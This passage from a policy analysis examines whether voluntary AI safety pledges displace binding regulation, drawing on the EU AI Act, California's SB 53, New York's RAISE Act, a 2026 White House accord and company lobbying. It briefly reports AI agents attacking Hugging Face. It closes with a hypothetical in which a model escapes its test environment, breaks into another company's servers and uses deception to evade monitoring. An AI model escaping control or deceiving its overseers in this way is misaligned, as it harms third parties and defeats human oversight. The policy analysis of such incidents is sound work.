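On these costs alone, a company would not sign the pledge in the last row, but it might sign to please customers or to influence the law's content. If signing helped it get a law that cost 60 instead of 100, its expected cost would be 46, slightly less than with no pledge. The public would still gain if better design made the law cheaper. But if the law cost less because it was weaker, and produced only 60 units of safety, expected safety would fall to 44. Counting how many laws pass therefore cannot rule out displacement.

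The calculation also leaves out time, which matters to the defenders' case. Suppose a law would take three years to come into force and then produce 100 units of safety a year. A pledge that produces 20 units a year from today adds 60 units before the law takes effect. But if the pledge delays the law, the public loses 80 units for each year of delay, because it gets 20 instead of 100. A delay of nine months would cancel the benefit.

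Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett show that under certain conditions everyone is better off when companies regulate themselves, once the money saved on lobbying and campaigning is counted. In their model, people give up on a law only if the companies' voluntary improvements are good enough to make a costly campaign not worthwhile. This assumes that people know how much the companies have improved, which they mostly don't for AI because few outsiders check.

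*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that the benefits of private governance might be smaller than those of government regulation, and that they depend on companies making a genuine effort. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. In an earlier version of their model, they conclude that when a regulator exists, a company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, while activists use boycotts to make such rules more likely.

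The threat of a law matters in all these models. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies in the United States cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. If the same is true of AI, a government that rules out legislation should expect weaker pledges. In the example above, if the chance of a law were only 10% and a pledge would halve it, the company would pay at most 5 for the pledge, not 30.

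### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The best direct evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to test how three groups that demand environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

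In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra wrote that companies may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so that costly regulation seems unnecessary. Malhotra suggested that stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply, might similarly help to prevent a tax.

The effect extended even to activists and officials, who have more reason than ordinary voters to ask what a voluntary programme requires. But an experiment can measure only what people say they want. In a real debate over a bill, opponents of the industry would point out the programme's weaknesses, and an accident could destroy the goodwill the programme had earned. Pollution is also a more familiar problem than a model that deceives its testers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for AI.

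Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined. On this evidence, the Hiroshima Reporting Framework should do fairly little to discourage legislation, because Meta and xAI have not reported. A pledge signed by all the leading American developers would discourage it more. Full participation could also make a pledge more useful for safety because, if all the signatories kept their word, none would have to worry that a rival was ignoring the rules.

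### The European proposal of November 2023

In autumn 2023 the European Union was close to finishing its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, but talks with national governments stalled in November when France, Germany and Italy objected.

The three governments set out an alternative in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI and leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have had to publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. A governance body could have helped write guidelines and check that developers followed them. Governments would have considered penalties only after systematic breaches.

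All three countries belong to the G7, whose leaders had welcomed the Hiroshima Code about three weeks earlier. In their paper, the governments suggested that the European codes could follow the Hiroshima principles. This is the most direct evidence that anyone used the G7's work to argue against binding law. That argument also fits poorly with the code's role as a stopgap, since the European Union was already writing the kind of lasting rules that the code was meant to precede.

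Industry influence probably played a part. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha both opposed strict duties for foundation models, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held a stake in it. But the governments also had their own reasons. They wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, and they argued that the risks came from how people used AI, not from the technology itself, a view they could sincerely have held without any lobbying.

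The three governments' proposal for a voluntary code in place of the law failed. On 8 December negotiators agreed on binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable models. The three governments may still have won lighter duties than the Parliament had originally wanted.

A voluntary code could not easily displace the law in this case because the law was so close to passing. The Parliament had already voted for its position and could block any agreement it disliked. A code would have been much more likely to prevent a law that nobody had yet drafted, but that effect would also be harder to detect because there would be no abandoned bill.

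### Relief from American state laws

In the United States, the main target has been state legislation. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI action plan. It proposed that AI companies voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and expertise in return for relief from state laws, including those on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

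OpenAI was openly offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. It had some reasonable arguments. Federal agencies know more than most states about biological weapons and foreign hackers, and 50 different safety laws could impose costs without adding much safety. But the figure of 781 state bills made the burden look larger than it was, since most state bills never pass and many of these had nothing to do with frontier safety. The exchange was also uneven, because a company could end its cooperation whenever it liked, while the states would have lost their power to make rules until Congress gave it back.

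OpenAI made a narrower version of the same request in a letter to Governor Newsom that August, when California was considering SB 53. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt a general exemption of this kind. Anthropic supported the bill.

Others tried to stop state laws without offering a pledge in return. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An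 executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on court rulings and on how much each state needs the money.

These efforts complicate the critics' account. If pledges were the industry's main defence against regulation, lobbyists would probably have relied on them most in campaigning for the ban. Instead, supporters of the ban mostly argued that the United States had to compete with China and that companies could not cope with differing state rules. Pledges may make such arguments more acceptable, but companies have many other ways to oppose a law.

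### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short safety agreement. The White House calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here simply means AI.

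Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
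2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

As written, the White House accord with AI developers is more demanding than the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, because a company has to let someone else examine its controls. But the government announced no way to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

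The companies at first had no deadlines either. They agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
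| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since a company will either have an auditor on 31 December or not. But Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. None of the five deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and a company could meet the last one by trying to hold a meeting, even if the meeting never took place. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

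Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei both called the accord "a start", but David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI again, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as a declaration that the job was done. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies commit to them regardless.

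Outside commentators were also divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. Some of this disagreement is about whether replacing legislation with pledges would be bad at all, since a libertarian would consider a pledge that makes a law unnecessary a success.

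The accord probably didn't displace much legislation when the companies signed it. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House AI task force report were obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". If the chance of a law was only 10% and the accord halved it, the numbers above would give expected safety of 24 with the accord and 10 without it, so the public would be better off with the accord even though it made a law less likely.

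The accord could do more harm after November's midterm elections, because there is now more legislation for it to displace. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump can veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. To justify a veto, he could point to six companies with new auditors and board committees. Congress has not yet voted on such a bill, so there is no evidence that the accord has changed anyone's vote.

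Companies also keep signing new pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports that it is unclear how binding they are. Counting the accord and the Paris declaration, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed three statements in about ten weeks. This pace might show growing concern, but it also suggests that companies give up little by signing.

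### Companies that ask for laws

The wording of the first major pledge supports defenders of voluntary commitments. According to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and promised to pursue legislation with both parties. Such wording is limited evidence, however, because companies that wanted pledges to replace laws would presumably not say so in the pledges.

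The companies therefore accepted in writing that regulation might follow. They did not promise to support it, and three of them resisted California's SB 1047 the next year. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Three years after the pledge, Congress had not passed such a law, and it is unclear whether the pledge helped prevent one.

In 2026 several companies became much more specific about the regulation they wanted. That July, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the three agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States, but not on the government's role. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory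 national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the proposal includes testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published again on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. He also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, two months after signing an accord that Trump had praised as self-policing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers "a starting point" for shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

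These proposals are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the displacement argument, in which companies sign pledges to avoid any legislation. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules only 19 days before it signed the accord.

There are reasons to be cautious about companies' support for federal AI legislation. A company risks little by proposing a law unless Congress acts on it, so it can support an ambitious federal law that is unlikely to pass while opposing a modest state bill that might. And if Congress passed weak national rules and barred states from going further, Californians could have less protection than they do now. OpenAI's requests in 2025 make this a reasonable concern, although its position may have changed after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

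Third, a company may want a law because it is already paying for some of what the law would require. If complying would cost 100 and Anthropic already spends 80 of that, the law would cost it only 20 more, while a competitor that spends nothing would have to pay the full 100. Making the competitor spend that money would make Anthropic relatively more competitive, and it could also make everyone safer. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

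### Lobbying and political spending

How a company spends its money is a better, though imperfect, guide to its priorities than an essay. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million lobbying the federal government, while Meta reported about $26 million. These totals cover all subjects the companies lobbied on, from taxes to chip exports, and do not show which side a company took on a particular bill.

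Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledged funding. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group says it wants national rules instead of differing state laws. One of the first candidates it opposed was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier developers.

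Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its spending matches its public requests, at least in direction. In the same month, it dropped its own promise to pause. A company that finds being careful alone too great a disadvantage has a good reason to want a law that also binds its competitors.

OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Brockman gave money to Leading the Future personally, but he also signed the White House accord for OpenAI and is named as an author of its November statement on keeping people in control. He may want strong federal rules and still object to state ones. Yet the RAISE Act mainly required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting less than a year after the campaign against Bores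 began.

Congress could test how serious the companies are by drafting a bill that makes the accord's outside audits compulsory, sets penalties for skipping them and lets states keep stricter laws. The six signatories have already accepted the audits in principle, so they could object only to the penalties or to the stricter state laws.

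## How voluntary texts turn into law

Soft law hardens when legislators write its content into binding law. This has happened to parts of the OECD and G7 texts on AI, and to the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. Legislators have typically added duties and penalties, but California and New York left out the most demanding promise, which was not to release a model that the company cannot make safe. Some of the voluntary texts also drew on existing laws and bills.

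### The privacy guidelines of 1980

Defenders of the AI principles can point to an encouraging precedent from the OECD itself. On 23 September 1980 its Council adopted non-binding guidelines on privacy and the flow of personal data across borders. They contain eight principles, which include limits on collecting data, reasonable security, and a person's right to see and correct data about themselves. The OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011) traces their influence on later laws:

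| Country | Law | What legislators took | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Privacy Act, 1988 | 11 principles based directly on the guidelines | Extended the act to private companies in 2001 |
| New Zealand | Privacy Act, 1993 | 12 principles, the first four of them on collecting data | Added a principle on unique identifiers |
| Canada | Private-sector privacy act, in force from 2001 | Ten principles from a Canadian model code | Made a voluntary code compulsory |
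| Japan | Personal information act, 2003 | The OECD principles | Covered only businesses with data on more than 5,000 people |

Canada's version went through two voluntary stages before it became law. A Canadian Standards Association committee of companies, officials, trade unionists and civil society groups wrote the model code, starting from the OECD guidelines. It added a separate principle on consent and a right to challenge an organisation's compliance. Parliament then attached the code to a statute and required organisations to follow it.

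But Parliament also specified that "should" in the code marks a recommendation and creates no obligation. If a legislature adopted the Hiroshima Code on the same terms, much of its detail would stay optional, because the G7 wrote most of it with "should".

Nearly all OECD countries had also set up a privacy enforcement authority by 2011, though many of these authorities started with limited powers. The OECD was less successful with its second aim of stopping privacy laws from obstructing international trade in data. Japan and Korea, for example, prohibited sending data abroad without consent.

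There are three reasons not to expect the AI principles to repeat this success. The first is the delay, since the laws in the table came eight to 23 years after the guidelines. On that schedule, laws inspired by the 2019 AI Principles would arrive between 2027 and 2042.

The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines followed legislation as well as leading to it. More than a third of the OECD's 24 members already had national privacy laws by 1980, and the expert group drew on their experience. At the same time, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was preparing a binding data protection convention. The OECD considers its guidelines particularly influential in countries that had not yet legislated. It calls their effect on the European Union's 1995 privacy directive "less clear", a credible admission because the OECD has an interest in claiming credit.

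Finally, the guidelines gave legislators wording but no reason to use it, so results differed widely between countries. Australia passed a general law. In the United States, the Department of Commerce wrote to 750 corporations urging them to adopt the guidelines, and Congress legislated only for particular sectors, such as health care and credit reporting.

### The definition of an AI system

The most widely copied part of the OECD AI Principles is the definition of an AI system. A definition imposes no duties, but in a statute it helps to decide who has them. These are the main versions:

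| Text | Autonomy | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | The same, plus content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Same as OECD, 2023 |
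| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Same as OECD, 2023 | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| California's SB 53, 2025, and New York's RAISE Act | A system "varies in its level of autonomy" | None |

The Council of Europe's negotiators copied the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, changing little more than "can influence" to "may influence". They credited the OECD in the convention's explanatory report.

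The European Union's path was less direct, because the OECD adopted some phrases from a European bill before European negotiators adopted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. According to the OECD, its members updated the definition urgently, before finishing a wider review of the principles, partly to align it with rules under negotiation in the European Union and Japan. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had listed "content" among an AI system's outputs two years before the OECD did. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 already referred to "explicit or implicit objectives" and to "physical or virtual environments".

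The European Union did not adopt all of the OECD's changes to the definition of AI. It kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time. It also explained in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The OECD could use a broad definition because its recommendation is not binding, but the maker of an elaborate spreadsheet needs to know whether a statute applies to it.

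California's definition of AI probably came from the OECD through an American agency. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its own voluntary guidance, using the phrase "engineered or machine-based system". California used that phrase in a 2024 law and again in its safety law, SB 53, and New York repeated it in its own safety law. Neither safety law credits the OECD. The definition matters less in these two states than in Europe, because the amount of computing used to train a model largely determines whether their laws apply.

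Shared definitions are the best-documented case of voluntary AI texts turning into law, since anyone can compare the wording. They are also the case least directly connected to safety. They save companies legal work and give legislators one less thing to argue about, but they don't require anyone to test a model.

### The Hiroshima Code and European law

The clearest influence of the G7's Hiroshima Code on law is in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which lists much the same dangers as the code's first action, in much the same order. Both lists end with a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an ...", a phrase too odd for two groups of drafters to have written independently.

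European negotiators agreed on the AI Act less than six weeks after the G7 published its code. The European Commission took part in both sets of talks, so its officials probably carried the list over into the Act, though only the negotiating papers could confirm this. The G7's work helped the people writing the law, but it also helped France, Germany and Italy, which cited it in the same weeks to argue against binding rules for foundation models.

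The European Union added duties that the G7 could not impose. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. The list of dangers appears only in a recital, so it helps to interpret these duties but does not create a separate obligation to test for each danger. The AI Act also leaves out some of the G7 code. For instance, it does not require developers to work on climate change or global health.

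The Hiroshima Code is more loosely connected to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU code and received comments from more than 1,000 participants. The AI Act had instructed the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account, and the two codes overlap on risk assessment, outside testing, incident reporting and the security of model weights.

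But the structure of the European code's safety chapter looks more like the Seoul commitments. A developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance which risks would be unacceptable, and applies the framework to each model. Unlike the G7 and Seoul texts, the code also requires the developer to send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. The experts chose four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination, which is on the G7's list, is not one of the four.

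The European Union pairs its voluntary Code of Practice with binding law. A developer that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The Hiroshima Code imposes no similar duty on developers that ignore it.

### From company frameworks to state law

Safety frameworks began as company documents, and companies at the Seoul summit then promised governments that they would publish them. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act later made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers.

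Legislators acknowledged that they were drawing on voluntary practice. In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators found that major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislators made nearly the same finding in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, announced that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that all developers would compete on equal terms.

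A comparison with the Seoul text, as AGORA gives it, shows what changed:

| Subject | Promise at Seoul | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set levels at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated | Describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" |
| Outside testers | Consider their results "as appropriate" | Describe its approach to using them, and summarise their role in each new model's assessment |
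| Changes of approach | Explain them publicly, with reasons | Publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days |
| A model that cannot be made safe | Do not develop or deploy it | None; describe how it reviews safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
| Breaking the commitment | No legal penalty | Civil penalty |

California made the softer promises enforceable but left out the hardest one. It also changed the commitment on thresholds. At Seoul, companies promised to say which risks they would not accept. California requires developers to explain how they recognise a dangerous capability, but not to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

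New York's legislature tried to stay closer to the Seoul promise. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the bill largely replicated the White House and Seoul commitments and held companies to "even less than what they promised". The version that passed in June 2025 still banned developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

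Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and signed the amended version, which dropped the ban, on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports for the IAPP that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Both explanations could be true. A developer could fairly ask how much risk is unreasonable, but legislators could have defined the term instead of removing the ban.

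New York went further than California in two respects. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each kind of risk, while in California it need only describe how it "approaches" each one. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and add reporting requirements. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's legislators had also scaled back their bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so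 the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

This is good evidence of industry influence, because the committee connects the changes to the opposition. It is weaker evidence that the public lost a better law, because Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier and might have vetoed SB 53 too if it had kept the audits.

These laws also had sources other than voluntary commitments. Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols, three months before the Seoul summit. After Newsom vetoed it, he asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 largely followed their report. The companies' frameworks probably made SB 53, the narrower bill, easier to pass, since it mostly required large developers to do what several already did. The frameworks may also have made it easier for legislators to accept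 weaker requirements.

Later legislators can restore what earlier ones removed. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan, closely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident. But it counts any theft of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control over such a model, whether or not someone gets hurt.

### A law that enforces a company's own rules

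The main objection to this kind of hardening is that companies still set their own standards. The California committee acknowledged that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply more easily by setting itself low standards. A vague framework may even be legally safer, because a court can hardly punish a company for breaking a promise with no clear meaning. Stelling and colleagues found that vagueness was the main fault in the frameworks companies wrote before either law took effect.

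In California, each AI developer writes its own rules, but Canada's privacy law shows that a voluntary code can become law with the same rules for everyone. Companies helped write the Canadian model code, and Parliament then applied its ten principles to every organisation.

A developer can also choose which of its promises become binding. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it removed the voluntary policy's commitment to pause. Even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it lawfully by publishing the new version and a justification.

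Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply. The state depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hiroshima Reporting Framework has almost the same weakness, except that SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

California's SB 53 makes it an offence for a company to break its own promises. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that the law does not specify what a company must put in its framework, but the company has to follow whatever it writes. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Under the Hiroshima reporting rules, a company that overstates its testing risks, at most, removal from the OECD's list, whereas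 California's attorney general can sue a company that does the same under SB 53.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not following the framework's requirements for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company rejected this. The accusation doesn't show that OpenAI did anything wrong, but before 2026 an outsider could only have complained that the company had broken its word. Now a court could decide whether it broke the law, and would have to do so by interpreting a document that OpenAI wrote.

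A promise can also have legal consequences without a special AI law. When California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, the first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. American authorities have long used similar laws against companies that mislead customers about privacy. Some liability for false assurances therefore existed before SB 53. The law's larger contribution is to require developers to make specific promises, so they can no longer avoid the risk by staying silent.

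On balance, such a law is better than the voluntary frameworks it came from, provided it does not prevent stricter rules later. It covers large developers that would never have volunteered, and it lets the public compare developers' documents. It could still entrench the industry's approach if legislators treat the existence of a framework as proof of safety. California's legislators left some room to tighten the requirements by making developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Most of those standards are still unwritten, and companies are helping to write them.

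### When law shapes the voluntary reports

Binding law accounts for some of the apparent effect of soft law. In their reports under the Hiroshima Code, companies cited European Union legislation as an influence on their practices. The headline of Hersey's MLex article called this a hint of a "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow European rules even outside Europe.

When the first reports appeared in spring 2025, the AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. A company that described a new procedure for handling incidents may therefore have created it for European regulators and then also reported it to the OECD, in which case the G7 system publicised the procedure but was not the reason for it.

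This affects how much credit the Hiroshima Code deserves. A researcher who attributed every practice in the reports to the code would overstate its effect, especially for large American developers, which nearly all sell in Europe. A fairer test would be to examine practices that the G7 asks for but the AI Act does not require, such as sharing information about incidents with other companies. If developers began doing more of that after October 2023, European law would be a poor explanation for the change.

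## How binding AI laws compare with the commitments

Binding AI laws let officials demand information and impose penalties, which nobody can do under the Hiroshima Code. But the laws have large gaps. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that the state's AI safety law did not require a report, and lawyers disagree about whether European law did. Governments have also narrowed or postponed some binding rules, sometimes after industry asked them to. There is little evidence so far that any AI law has made models safer.

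### Four texts compared

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds only the states that ratify it.

| | Hiroshima Code | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | Council of Europe convention |
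|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that choose to follow it | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable models | Developers of very large models, mainly those with high revenue | States, which choose how to deal with private companies |
| Precision | 11 broad actions, mostly "should" | Broad duties, with detailed steps in an optional Code of Practice | Exact deadlines and documents, but developers set their own safety standards | Broad principles |
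| Who verifies | Nobody | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can investigate | Oversight bodies in each state; states also report to one another |
| Cost of a breach | At most, removal from a web page | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation | None for companies, unless national law sets one |
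| How the text changes | Agreement among the G7 governments | New EU legislation, though the Commission can adjust the computing threshold itself | New state legislation | Acceptance by every state that has joined |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, because the law contains no private right of action, according to the National Law Review.

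Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies exactly how safe a model has to be. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it does not set a limit on how much may remain. The Code of Practice and SB 53 both leave that limit to the developer.

Defenders of soft law often say that it can keep up with technology better than legislation can, and this was true of the first versions. The G7 produced the Hiroshima Code in five months, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The difference is smaller for revisions, since the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to entry into force in July 2026. The convention is the slowest of the four to amend, because a single government can hold up a change. Companies can change their own policies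 by far the fastest, but this also lets them remove safeguards quickly, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### An incident in testing

Suppose a developer's staff discover on 1 March that an unreleased model they are testing has escaped from the test environment, broken into another company's servers and copied some files. Nobody has been injured, and the other company has not noticed the break-in.

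Under the fourth action of the Hiroshima Code, a developer should work towards sharing information about incidents with industry, governments, civil society and researchers. The G7 set no deadline and named no office to receive reports. If the developer doesn't share the information, the heaviest sanction it faces is removal from the OECD's list.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it calls for a first report within five days, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that fails to report risks the 3% fine.

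It could argue that the model was not yet on the market. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Read literally, this might exempt a company's most capable model from the reporting duty. It could also argue that the incident was not serious. The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. A few copied files may not qualify, although a developer that had signed the Code of Practice would find this harder to argue, because the code gives cyberattacks their own deadline.

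In California the developer would have to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, by 16 March, but only if this was a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires all of the following:

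- the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour; and
- the way it did so showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The developer could dispute each of these. It might say that the model had only used every available means to finish its task, or that the theft of a few files is far from a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often could not judge such claims without the information that a report is supposed to supply. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same incident could fall outside all three state laws.

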